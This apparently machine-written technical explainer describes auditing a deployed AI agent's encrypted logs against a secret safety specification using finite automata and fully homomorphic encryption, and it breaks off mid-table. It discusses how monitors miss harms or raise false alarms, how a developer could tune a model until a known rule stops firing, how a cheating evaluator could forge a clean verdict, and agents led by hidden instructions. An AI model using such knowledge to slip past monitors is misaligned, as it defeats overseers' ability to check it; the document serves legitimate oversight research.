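# Auditing a deployed AI system's encrypted logs against a secret safety specification with fully homomorphic encryption

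## The audit problem and the ideas it rests on

Encrypted auditing lets an outsider check a deployed AI system's outputs against a set of safety rules without reading users' data or publishing the rules. It combines two older ideas. Runtime verification checks a running system's output step by step and raises an alert when the output breaks a formally stated rule. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets someone compute any function on encrypted data without decrypting it. Together, they let a computer apply the rules to an encrypted record and produce an encrypted answer that only the key holder, which may be one party or a group, can decrypt.

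The log is the ordered record of what the deployed model produced or did. Each entry is an event, which can be a reply, a tool call or a token. A tool call is a request that makes an outside program do something, such as send an email. A token is the fragment of text that a language model produces at one step. The specification is the confidential set of safety rules. The verdict is a single bit that indicates whether the log so far breaks the specification.

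### What each party wants to hide

An audit of this kind involves users, the developer who runs the model, and the auditor. The most obvious concern is the users' privacy. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that may read internal pricing documents but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge whether an email breaks this rule, an auditor needs the user's instructions, the recipient, the text of the email and the source of that text. Unencrypted, this material exposes internal costs and customer names, even if the email is never sent. The developer usually has all of it already, so encrypting the log for an audit protects users from the auditor but not from the developer.

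Developers also have secrets, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the workings of their products. Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring*, describe the similar case of a bank that must prove to auditors that it follows the rules without revealing its trading algorithms. The auditor may want to hide the specification, and it needs a verdict that other people will believe.

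The easiest way to keep the data private would be for the developer to run the rules itself and report the result. Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* that such results lack credibility wherever third-party validation matters. If hospitals certified themselves, for example, the public would not have much confidence in the certificates.

Legislators have also started to call for outside evaluation of AI developers. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) requires companies that develop the largest models and take in more than $500 million a year to hire an independent auditor annually. It is the first such mandate in a US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the European Union, *Article 92*, in the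 European Commission's online text of the AI Act, allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models and the Commission to appoint independent experts to do the work. Neither provision mentions encrypted checks of output logs. The Illinois audit covers the developer's published safety framework and related duties, and the statute protects trade secrets with older methods, such as on-premises review and limits on note-taking.

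### Why a specification might be secret

Building codes and food-safety rules are public, so keeping a safety rule secret needs a justification. One justification is commercial. In *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues (2022) observe that specifications generally contain proprietary information or sensitive parameters learned from private data.

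Some rules are also dangerous to publish. A precise rule for catching a model that helps someone make a nerve agent has to name the substances and steps that matter, so a reader could learn them from the rule. The Illinois law lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets.

Publishing the specification also makes it easier to game. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of England's National Health Service, which ties hospital funding to performance metrics. Many hospitals reorganised themselves to do well on the metrics, and at the Mid-Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust the pursuit of financial targets led to the neglect of patients. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI developer who knows the exact rule could train or filter a model until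 the rule stops firing, while the behaviour it was meant to catch continues in another form. The developer would also learn from a published specification which inputs and outputs the auditor looks at.

Other evaluators have the same worry. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes hiding the scoring rubric from applicants so that they cannot tailor their applications to it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission require an AI provider to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, where this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

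Secrecy has drawbacks for the people being monitored, though. The 2026 post *Auditor in a Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing* notes that the same system can search conversations for help with bioweapons or for political affiliation, depending on the description it is given. The monitored party cannot see that description. Nor can the hospital in the earlier example raise its care to a standard that nobody has told it about. The sensible compromise is probably to publish the principle ("the agent must not leak confidential files") and hide details such as the thresholds, the word lists, and the exact order of events that triggers an alarm.

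Who should be kept in the dark depends on the reason for the secrecy. That gives three possible arrangements.

If the concern is that the developer will game the test, the auditor owns the specification and keeps it secret from the developer. The auditor then knows exactly what it is testing, but the developer has to let rules it can't see run on its log, and will want some limit on what those rules can extract.

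If the concern is misuse by the public, the developer can own the specification and share it with the auditor in confidence. This hides the rules from users who might try to evade them, but lets the auditor read them and object to weak ones. Since both the developer and the auditor know the specification, encryption only needs to protect the log.

The developer may also own the specification and hide it from the auditor, typically because the rules are a trade secret. A specification that never raises an alarm passes every log, so a clean verdict against unknown rules gives the auditor very little assurance unless the developer also proves something about the rules.

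### A rule as a finite automaton

Computing on encrypted data is slow, so the rules need a form that requires little computation per event, such as a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a finite number of states, reads labels one by one, and uses a fixed table to move between states. Labels are yes-or-no facts that the specification uses to describe events.

Take the rule that an agent must not send anything outside the company once it has opened a confidential file. Two labels are enough. *Read* is true of an event that opens a confidential file, and *send* is true of an event that sends something outside. The automaton has three states:

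```
            read                 send
  CLEAN ------------> EXPOSED ------------> VIOLATED
```

The picture leaves out the events that change nothing, and the case of a single event that does both things at once. The transition table has every case:

| Current state | Neither label | Read only | Send only | Read and send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Exposed | Clean | Violated |
| Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Violated | Violated |
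| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the agent emails a client, opens the salary file, answers a question from its user and then emails the client again. The automaton starts in Clean and stays there after the first email. The salary file moves it to Exposed, the answer leaves it there, and the second email moves it to Violated. The automaton can treat the two emails differently, even if they are identical, because its state records that the agent has opened the salary file. A filter that examined each event alone would have to pass both emails or block both. *Auditor in a Box* raises this problem for AI companies whose contracts forbid them to retain customer data. These companies can examine only one query at a time, so they miss a set of harmless-looking queries that are dangerous together.

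In mathematical notation a deterministic finite automaton is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is the set of states, Σ the set of possible inputs, δ the transition table, q₀ the starting state and F the set of final states, which here stand for violation. If σₜ is the combination of labels true of event t, the automaton computes

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ),

and the verdict after event t is 1 exactly when qₜ belongs to F. The example has three states and 2² = 4 possible inputs, hence a table of twelve entries. After a million events the automaton still stores one state out of three and forgets everything else.

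Only some rules can be checked this way. A bad prefix is a finite opening stretch of a log after which the rule is broken whatever follows. The four events above form a bad prefix, because nothing the agent does later can unsend the email. A rule is a safety property if every log that breaks it has a bad prefix. "The agent eventually answers every complaint" is not a safety property, because however long a complaint has waited, the answer might still come with the next event. Adding a deadline, such as "within twenty events", makes it one. For any safety property in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for rules about sequences, there is an automaton that recognises exactly the bad prefixes.

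### Computing on ciphertexts

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but anyone who wants to compute on the data has to decrypt it first. FHE removes that step. Write Enc(x) for the ciphertext, the encrypted form of x, and Dec for decryption. An FHE scheme supplies a further procedure, Eval, such that for any function f

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x).

The party that runs Eval is the evaluator. It handles ciphertexts from beginning to end and never learns x or f(x).

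A toy scheme with whole numbers shows how it is possible to compute on encrypted data. The secret key is an odd number, in this example 101. To encrypt a bit m, we pick random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and compute c = 101q + 2r + m. To decrypt, we divide c by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0. With q = 7 and r = 3, the bit 1 becomes 714. With q = 4 and r = 2, the same bit becomes 409. Suppose an evaluator who doesn't know the key adds these two ciphertexts. The sum is 1,123, which leaves an even remainder of 12 and so decrypts to 0, the "exclusive or" of 1 and 1. If the evaluator multiplies them instead, the product is 292,026, which leaves an odd remainder of 35 and so decrypts to 1, the logical "and" of 1 and 1. Together with the constant 1, these two operations are enough to build any logical circuit, including the transition table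 of an automaton.

The bit 1 encrypted to two different numbers because every encryption uses fresh randomness. This randomness matters for an audit log because the labels are single bits. If each bit always had the same ciphertext, an evaluator could sort the log into two groups and guess which group was which.

The randomness also causes the main difficulty. The small quantity 2r + m, called the noise, hides the pattern. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of 101, and anyone with a few of them could find the key by computing their greatest common divisor. But noise grows as the evaluator computes. The two ciphertexts above began with remainders of 7 and 5, which addition raised to 12 and multiplication to 35. Multiplying the product by 409 again raises the noise to 175, which is larger than the key. The remainder is then 74, an even number, so decryption returns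 0 instead of 1. Practical schemes use very different mathematics and far larger numbers, but they have the same problem.

Bootstrapping is the slow operation that reduces the noise in a ciphertext so that computation can continue. It runs the decryption procedure as an encrypted computation, in which the evaluator uses an encrypted version of the secret key to decrypt the noisy ciphertext. Decryption removes the old noise, and because it runs under encryption, the result is a new ciphertext of the same bit. The noise in this new ciphertext depends only on the settings of the scheme.

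The key holder generates three kinds of key. The public key is used to encrypt data, and the secret key, which stays with the key holder, is used to decrypt it. The evaluation key lets the evaluator compute on ciphertexts. In schemes that bootstrap, it includes a bootstrapping key, which the key holder derives from the secret key in a form that is safe to share.

The key holder can avoid bootstrapping by choosing settings that support a known number of operations and stopping there, which cryptographers call the "leveled" approach. This works for a finished log of known length. But a deployed model's log keeps growing, and the settings must be chosen before the first operation, so a continuous audit will eventually need bootstrapping. Bootstrapping is slow. In TFHE, an FHE scheme suited to logical operations on bits, the basic building block is the multiplexer (CMux), which uses an encrypted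 bit to select one of two ciphertexts. Banno and colleagues put the two bootstrapping operations they use at almost a hundred and almost a thousand times slower than one CMux.

CKKS, the other relevant scheme, suits approximate arithmetic on real numbers, which neural networks use. It packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and works on them together, but multiplications use up a limited number of levels, after which the evaluator must bootstrap, as with the other scheme. Kun, a Google engineer, treats homomorphic encryption as a way of turning the conflict between privacy and capability into a question of cost. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presents a compiler that converts existing AI models to run on encrypted inputs. Its demonstrations include detecting fraud and finding anomalies in encrypted network traffic, with programs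 much smaller than a modern language model.

### Curious parties and cheating parties

Cryptographers classify protocols by how badly a participant can behave before the guarantees fail. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, while a malicious party may deviate from it in any way.

FHE by itself keeps data secret from a semi-honest evaluator, but it does not guarantee that the evaluator did the computation. Anyone with the public key can encrypt the message "no violation" and return it as the result, and this ciphertext looks like a real one. Luo and colleagues concede that a malicious server in their own system could similarly return a well-formed ciphertext that contains a false score.

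Published protocols make different assumptions about how the parties behave. Banno and colleagues allow the party that supplies the data to be malicious but assume that the server holding the specification is semi-honest. Henzinger and colleagues and Karimi and colleagues assume that everyone is semi-honest. That assumption may be reasonable for a hospital device that reports to a service its owner has chosen. An AI developer whose product is being judged has stronger motives to cheat, so a protocol for auditing one should rely on good behaviour no more than necessary.

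### From glucose readings to language models

The method comes from outside AI. Banno and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as "oblivious online monitoring" and tested it on blood glucose readings. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), by Waga and colleagues, extends it to signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for rules about measurements that change over time. Research on the method still usually uses medical and vehicle data. The field is also still small, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a paper on monitoring physical systems, reports "very few works on private monitoring". Related research checks records of business processes. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption to compare a client's hidden trace with a server's hidden model of how the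 process should run, and finds that the encrypted operations take most of the running time.

Researchers have built several of the pieces separately for language models. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) turned parts of the EU's data-protection law into formal rules over an agent's trace, with a monitor that intercepts every tool call and output. The paper's abstract mentions no encryption. No attack succeeded when the relevant facts were extracted perfectly from the trace, but up to 12% of attacks succeeded when extraction had a 10% error rate. The rules were the same in both cases, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in getting correct labels out of messy text.

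*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs safety classifiers inside encrypted language-model inference, where an encrypted bit selects either the model's answer or a refusal. The system is designed to block harmful answers immediately and does not involve an auditor.

SealCall, by Luo and colleagues, is the closest published system to this method. In SealCall, an outside service scores an agent's proposed tool calls without seeing them, by comparing an encrypted numerical summary of each call and its context with encrypted examples of unsafe calls. The user's side holds the secret key and decides whether the call goes ahead. SealCall measures similarity to known unsafe calls, so it has no states or transition table.

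As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs an encrypted automaton over a language model's log. Evidence about the method comes from glucose monitors, vehicles and encrypted neural networks, so applying it to language models is extrapolation. Language models differ greatly from glucose sensors, for example, in at least two ways. A language model can produce dozens of tokens a second, while a glucose sensor produces one number every few minutes. Language model output is also harder to label, because a single comparison can show whether a glucose reading is above the limit but not whether a paragraph reveals a confidential price.

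## Writing a safety rule for model outputs as a finite automaton

An auditor has to turn a rule in English into a transition table, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a useful intermediate step. LTL combines labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→), and adds operators that refer to later events in the log.

| Formula | Name | True at an event when |
|---|---|---|
| X a | next | a is true at the following event |
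| G a | always | a is true at this event and every later one |
| F a | eventually | a is true at this event or some later one |
| a U b | until | b is true now or later, and a is true at every event before that |
| a W b | weak until | a U b is true, or a stays true forever |

Take the rule that an agent which has received personal data may not send an external message until the user consents. Let p be true of an event in which the agent receives personal data, m of an event that sends a message outside, and c of an event in which the user consents. The rule is then

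G(p → X(¬m W c)).

At every event, if personal data arrives, then from the next event onward the agent sends no external message until consent.

The rule uses a weak until because an ordinary until would also require the user to consent eventually, and the rule would then no longer be a safety property. With the weak until, an agent that never gets consent complies as long as it sends nothing, and every breach has a bad prefix that ends with the forbidden message. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) uses the same operator for a travel agent that may not book anything until it has checked the distance.

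### From the formula to the table

The translation rests on one equivalence:

a W b = b ∨ (a ∧ X(a W b)).

It splits a duty over the whole future into a check on the current event and the same duty starting from the next event. The duty ¬m W c has three cases. If c is true, the duty ends. If c is false and m is true, the agent has broken the duty. If both are false, the duty carries over unchanged.

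Each state of the automaton represents the requirements that still apply after the events so far. In Clean, only the original rule applies. In Holding, the original rule and the duty ¬m W c both apply. In Violated, nothing the agent does can satisfy the rule. If more personal data arrives while the automaton is in Holding, it only adds a second copy of the same duty, so three states are enough.

Three labels give 2³ = 8 possible inputs, and the full table has 24 entries:

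| Labels true of the event | From Clean | From Holding | From Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Clean | Holding | Violated |
| c | Clean | Clean | Violated |
| m | Clean | Violated | Violated |
| m, c | Clean | Clean | Violated |
| p | Holding | Holding | Violated |
| p, c | Holding | Holding | Violated |
| p, m | Holding | Violated | Violated |
| p, m, c | Holding | Holding | Violated |

The rows with several labels settle cases that the English sentence left open. Suppose a user writes, "Here is my address, and you may pass it to the courier." Both p and c are true of that event, but the automaton still moves to Holding, because the X in the formula starts the duty at the next event, so consent must come later. Whoever wrote the rule probably didn't intend this. Deleting the X fixes it and changes five of the 24 entries. One of those changes is less welcome, because an event that both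 receives personal data and sends a message then counts as a violation, even if the message is unrelated to the data.

Here is a short log, run by hand with the original formula:

| Event | What happens | Labels | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent emails a supplier about delivery times | m | Clean |
| 2 | The user types in a home address | p | Holding |
| 3 | The agent answers a question from the user | none | Holding |
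| 4 | The user agrees to share the address | c | Clean |
| 5 | The agent emails the address to the supplier | m | Clean |
| 6 | The agent opens the user's medical record | p | Holding |
| 7 | The agent emails the supplier again | m | Violated |

The verdict is 0 for the first six events and 1 from the seventh onward. The automaton takes only three labels as input, so its verdict is the same whether the last email leaked information or said only "thank you".

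Software such as Spot, which Banno and colleagues use, can do this translation automatically. ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), skips the full table and simplifies the remaining formula after each event. That works when the monitor can read the labels. An evaluator that holds only ciphertexts can't determine which case applies, so it needs the table in advance.

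### Three labels as three bits

The encrypted algorithms that Banno and colleagues designed read one bit at a time, so each event has to enter the automaton as a short string of bits, one per label. The automaton then needs some auxiliary states to keep its place in the middle of an event. If the bits arrive in the order c, m, p, the consent rule needs four of them:

| State | Bit read | Next state if 0 | Next state if 1 |
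|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | c | Free 1 | Free 1 |
| Holding | c | Bound 1 | Free 1 |
| Free 1 | m | Free 2 | Free 2 |
| Free 2 | p | Clean | Holding |
| Bound 1 | m | Bound 2 | Violated |
| Bound 2 | p | Holding | Holding |
| Violated | any | Violated | Violated |

The automaton reads event 7 as the bits 0, 1, 0. It starts in Holding, moves to Bound 1 on the first 0 (no consent), then to Violated on the 1 (a message), and stays there on the last 0.

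The order of the bits affects the number of states. In the order p, m, c, the same rule takes twelve states instead of seven, because the automaton's states have to record whether personal data arrived until it has read the other two bits. Whoever writes the specification can choose the order freely, so it is worth trying several.

### How large the automaton gets

The standard translation first turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. The size of this automaton can be exponential in the length of the formula. Making it deterministic can add a second exponential, so the upper bound is about 2^(2^L) states for a formula of length L. The consent rule has eight symbols, which gives a bound of 2^256, but its automaton has only three states.

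An automaton that reads the log backwards needs at most about 2^L states. An LTL formula refers to events later in the log, which this automaton has already read, so it can keep one yes-or-no value for each part of the formula. Banno and colleagues use such a reversed automaton in one of their two online algorithms.

Practical rules usually need far fewer states than these bounds allow, but the six blood glucose formulas that Banno and colleagues tested produced automata with 21 to 11,126 states. Three features account for much of the growth in the number of states in rules for AI agents.

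Counting takes few states. An automaton that counts up to k needs k + 1 states, so the rule "at most two transfers" needs four: zero, one, two, and three or more transfers.

Rules over moving windows need many states. The smallest automaton for "at most three external messages in any 100 consecutive events" has 161,701 states, because it must track when each recent message occurred. If the count instead resets every hour, with a label that marks the start of the hour, five states are enough. The hourly rule is weaker, though, since an agent can send three messages just before the reset and three just after. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that plain true-or-false temporal logic can't express a limit on a rate, such as the proportion of false alarms in a rolling window, without some finite encoding.

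A single automaton that applies the consent rule to n customers independently needs 2^n + 1 states, because each customer is either Clean or Holding and one extra state marks a violation. For twenty customers, that is more than a million states. The auditor can instead run twenty three-state automata side by side and raise the alarm if any of them reaches Violated. ContrAgent likewise checks each of its rules separately rather than merging them into one large formula.

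Side-by-side automata still need a fixed list of customers. A rule about "every payee" has no such list, and a finite automaton can't remember an unlimited number of names. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer logic that can refer to each payee by name. To keep a finite automaton, someone has to track the names beforehand and supply the result as a label, such as "this payee appears in the account history". This keeps the automaton small but makes the labelling harder. ContrAgent likewise keeps its counters outside the automaton, which reads only whether a count is over the limit. In *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, too, the automaton receives only the truth value of each inequality.

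### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Researchers have written many such rules for agents since 2025. Their systems all read the agent's actions unencrypted, and most block bad actions, whereas an auditor would only report them. The same rules could be used for either blocking or reporting.

The simplest rules concern one action at a time. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) writes each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule makes the agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. The rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for household robots were right 95.56% of the time when they fired, but caught only 70.96% of risky cases.

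Many policies depend on the sequence of events. A shop's policy might require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a test in which a guard built on a language model let an agent open and disclose an order for an unidentified customer. The paper's system, Agent-C, checks each proposed tool call against formal rules about the sequence of actions. It raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. A system that blocks every call that breaks a formal rule should reach 100% on that rule, so the more informative result may be that the agents also completed slightly more tasks. Agent-C can look up facts in the shop's database, such as the original payment method for an order. An auditor who has only the log can't check a refund rule that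 depends on such facts unless the developer records them.

MENTOR adds advice about what the agent should do next, because agents that receive only refusals tend to repeat the blocked call. Anand and colleagues count a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate on airline tasks from 34% to 61%. Such results have little bearing on auditing, since they depend on how the agent reacts to being corrected.

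ContrAgent is the closest of these systems to an encrypted audit. Its rules correspond to finite automata, and it can replay a finished log as well as intervene in a live session. In live customer-service tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the agent's rate of correctly refusing forbidden requests from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted requests fell from 91% to 90%. With the same procedures in the prompt instead, the agent correctly refused 94% of forbidden requests but succeeded on only 64% of permitted ones. On recorded logs, the rules caught about 75% of unsafe runs. They wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models tested.

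Kekatos and colleagues got much worse results on logs that other researchers had published. They wrote five general rules, such as "an irreversible action needs earlier approval", and checked them against recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

The problem was largely in the logs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, so the condition "unless approved" never applied and the rules flagged every risky type of action. Approvals couldn't have occurred, because the user in AgentDojo speaks only once, at the start. In logs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires confirmation, 52.5% of runs contained a clear permission before the agent changed anything. The consent rule would have the same problem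 as the AgentDojo rules if the developer's log didn't record consent. An auditor therefore has to agree with the developer on what the log will record before writing the specification.

More specific rules help reduce false alarms. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "flag every transfer" with "flag a transfer to a payee who has not appeared in the account data". False alarms fell from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

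### Rules about actions and rules about meaning

The rules that suit an automaton best use labels that a program can read directly from the log, such as tool names, arguments, permissions and counts. ContrAgent's rules for one benchmark included only the 37 policy requirements that could be decided from tool names, arguments and the order of calls.

| Rule | States | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
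| Verify identity before opening an account | 3 | Tool calls |
| Use the payroll tool only with permission | 2 | Tool calls and the permission list |
| At most two transfers | 4 | Tool calls |
| Show the standard risk warning before recommending a fund | 3 | Exact text for the warning, judgement for the recommendation |
| Never help anyone build a weapon | 2 | Judgement |

The last rule has one of the smallest automata in the table but is by far the hardest to check, because all of the difficulty is in assigning the label. Required disclosures are of intermediate difficulty. A program can find a fixed sentence by matching the text, but recognising a paraphrase or deciding whether a remark about a fund amounts to a recommendation takes judgement. A disclosure rule also needs a deadline. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) postpones checking rules without one, such as "a search must eventually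 lead to a citation", until the end of the run.

Temporal rules can still be useful when the labels rest on judgement. TemporalGuard, a system that *CaMeLoT* (2026) attributes to Cohen and others, turns a conversation's messages into labels and then checks rules about the past. But the labelling step must do all the interpretation, because the automaton processes only the labels.

Two studies of R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, suggest which harms such rules can detect. Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records with five general rules. They explain that most of the harms, such as misinformation and unsafe advice, do not show in the structure of the log. ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, flagged 87.0% of the unsafe records, using rules based on the benchmark's own list of risks and a vocabulary that includes matching patterns in text. Xiao and colleagues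 report that the records it missed were the ones whose harm depended on meaning. Detailed rules can therefore catch more than the first result implies, although rules based on a benchmark's own categories may do less well elsewhere.

### How label errors reach the verdict

Violated is a permanent state, so a single false alarm spoils the verdict for the rest of the log. Take the two-state rule "never do h", and suppose that the labeller wrongly reports h in a fraction f of harmless events. If the errors are independent, the chance that a clean log of n events ends in a false violation is

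1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False reports of h | 100 events | 1,000 events | 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A labeller that is right 99.9% of the time will cause most clean logs of a thousand events to fail. To keep the risk of failing a clean log of a million events at 1%, the labeller could make only one false report per 100 million events.

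The consent rule is nearly as fragile, even though breaking it takes two labels. In a log with no personal data, where 5% of events send an external message and 1% record consent, one false p puts the automaton in Holding until the next consent or message. The message comes first about five times in six. With one false p per thousand events, a clean log of a thousand events has about a 56% chance of ending in Violated. A missed consent has the same effect as a false p, while a missed p or a false consent can hide a real breach.

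Misses combine differently, because the labeller must recognise both the personal data and the external message to catch a breach. If it recognises each 84% of the time and its errors are independent, it catches only 71% of breaches. It would still almost certainly catch an agent that breaks the rule ten times, if its errors were also independent from one breach to the next.

Kekatos and colleagues compared their keyword-based labels for 54 tool names with hand-made labels. The keyword method found 84% of the correct labels, and 90% of the labels it assigned were right, but its errors were systematic. If a keyword list misses a tool, it misses that tool every time, so ten breaches involving the tool are no easier to catch than one. They also replayed the AgentDojo runs with the same rules but four different ways of assigning tools to categories. The detection rate ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%,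 and the false alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%.

Labelling errors matter much less when a program reads the labels directly from tool calls. When Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential label in 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the share that ContrAgent caught rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. Most of the remaining misses came from requirements that no rule covered.

The log can also contain errors that don't involve judgement. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study events that arrive corrupted, lost, repeated or out of order, and ask which temporal rules are immune to each error. The consent rule isn't immune to any of them. If a consent and the message after it swap places, a compliant agent appears to have broken the rule. A duplicate can also produce a false violation, because an event with both p and m moves the automaton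 from Clean to Holding, and a second copy moves it to Violated.

One way to reduce false reports is to count alarms before reporting a violation. For the rule "never do h", an automaton that reports only the fifth alarm needs six states instead of two. If one event in a thousand raises a false alarm, this cuts the risk of a false report for a clean log of a thousand events from 63% to about 0.4%. However, a model that does h up to four times will usually pass. That may be acceptable for a rule about rude replies, but not for one about weapons, where the auditor would do better to have a person look after the first alarm.

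## Running a secret automaton over an encrypted log

In this method the evaluator knows the rules but can't read the log. Banno and colleagues leave the transition table unencrypted. It stays secret because it never leaves the evaluator's computer, where it serves as a wiring plan for operations on the encrypted labels. (In their protocol, the client who supplies the data also holds the key and receives the verdict.)

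The evaluator must not learn the automaton's current state either. Under the consent rule, for example, a move from Clean to Holding would reveal that personal data had just arrived. Because the evaluator can't look up the current state's row in the table, it keeps an encrypted value for every state and updates all of these values with each label.

### Ciphertexts and the encrypted switch

TFHE has three kinds of ciphertext, and the algorithms depend on their differences. The sizes below follow from the settings Banno and colleagues used.

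| Ciphertext | Contents | Size | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLWE | One bit | 4 KB | The verdict |
| TRLWE | 1,024 bits | 8 KB | The value stored for a state |
| TRGSW | One bit | 48 KB | A label from the log |

A TLWE ciphertext of a bit m is a list of random numbers a₁, …, aₙ followed by one more number,

b = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ + Δm + e.

The bits s₁, …, sₙ are the secret key, e is the noise, and Δ is a fixed step much larger than the noise. The key holder subtracts the sum a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ from b and checks whether the remainder is closer to 0 or to Δ. A TRLWE ciphertext uses polynomials with 1,024 coefficients instead of single numbers, so it can hold 1,024 bits. The evaluator can add two ciphertexts of either kind but can't multiply them.

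A TRGSW ciphertext allows a limited kind of multiplication. It is a stack of six TRLWE ciphertexts that hold the same bit at three different scales, with and without the secret key as a factor. To multiply a TRLWE ciphertext by that bit, the evaluator cuts its coefficients into small digits, multiplies each digit by the matching layer of the stack, and adds up the results. Cryptographers call this the external product and write it ⊡. The multiplexer (CMux) needs just one of them. In the form used by Ha and Lee, in *Patching and Extending the WWL+ Circuit Bootstrapping Method to FFT Domains*, it is

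CMux(d, c₁, c₀) = c₀ + d ⊡ (c₁ − c₀).

If the selector d holds 1, the two c₀ terms cancel and the result encrypts the same message as c₁; if d holds 0, it encrypts the same message as c₀. The evaluator does the same arithmetic in both cases and gets a new ciphertext that matches neither input, so it can't tell which one it selected.

In the toy scheme with whole numbers, multiplying two ciphertexts multiplied their noise. A CMux adds only a little noise, because the digits are small and the selector is 0 or 1. The evaluator can therefore run tens of thousands of CMuxes in a row before it has to bootstrap.

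The algorithms use five operations:

| Operation | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CMux | Selects one of two TRLWE ciphertexts | 1 |
| Table lookup | Selects one of 2ᵏ TRLWE ciphertexts, using k selectors | 2ᵏ − 1 CMux |
| Sample extraction | Copies one bit out of a TRLWE ciphertext as a TLWE ciphertext | Fast |
| Bootstrapping | Turns a noisy TLWE ciphertext into a fresh TRLWE ciphertext | Almost 100 CMux |
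| Circuit bootstrapping | Turns a noisy TLWE ciphertext into a fresh TRGSW ciphertext | Almost 1,000 CMux |

*TFHE*, the full account of the scheme by Chillotti, Gama and colleagues, reports that an ordinary bootstrapping takes 13 milliseconds on one processor core and a circuit bootstrapping takes 137 milliseconds. Evaluating an arbitrary function of ten bits without bootstrapping took 0.34 milliseconds.

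The last row of the table matters most. A CMux needs a TRGSW ciphertext as its selector but outputs a TRLWE ciphertext, so its output can't be the selector for another CMux until circuit bootstrapping converts it. Storing the automaton's current state as an encrypted number and using it to look up the next state would therefore require circuit bootstrapping, the slowest operation, for every label.

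### Starting from the end of the log

Chillotti and colleagues avoid the conversion by reading the log backwards. For each state q, the evaluator stores an encrypted bit v(q), which is 1 if an automaton in state q at this point of the log would finish in a final state. At the end of the log this bit is obvious, since nothing remains to be read. The evaluator then works towards the beginning:

1. Set v(q) to 1 for each final state and to 0 for each other state.
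2. Take the last label that has not yet been used, d. For each state q, replace v(q) with CMux(d, v(δ(q, 1)), v(δ(q, 0))), using the old values on the right.
3. Repeat step 2 until the first label has been used.
4. Return v(q₀), the value of the starting state, as the verdict.

Step 2 evaluates vᵢ₋₁(q) = vᵢ(δ(q, dᵢ)) under encryption. Because only the labels are selectors, the stored values can remain TRLWE ciphertexts throughout. Whoever encrypts the log can supply the labels as TRGSW ciphertexts from the start.

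Take the rule that a model may not produce two flagged outputs in a row. There is one label, which is 1 for a flagged output, and the automaton has three states:

| State | Next state if 0 | Next state if 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | Alert |
| Alert | Calm | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the log is 0, 1, 1. The evaluator starts with the third label:

| Step | v(Calm) | v(Alert) | v(Violated) |
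|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
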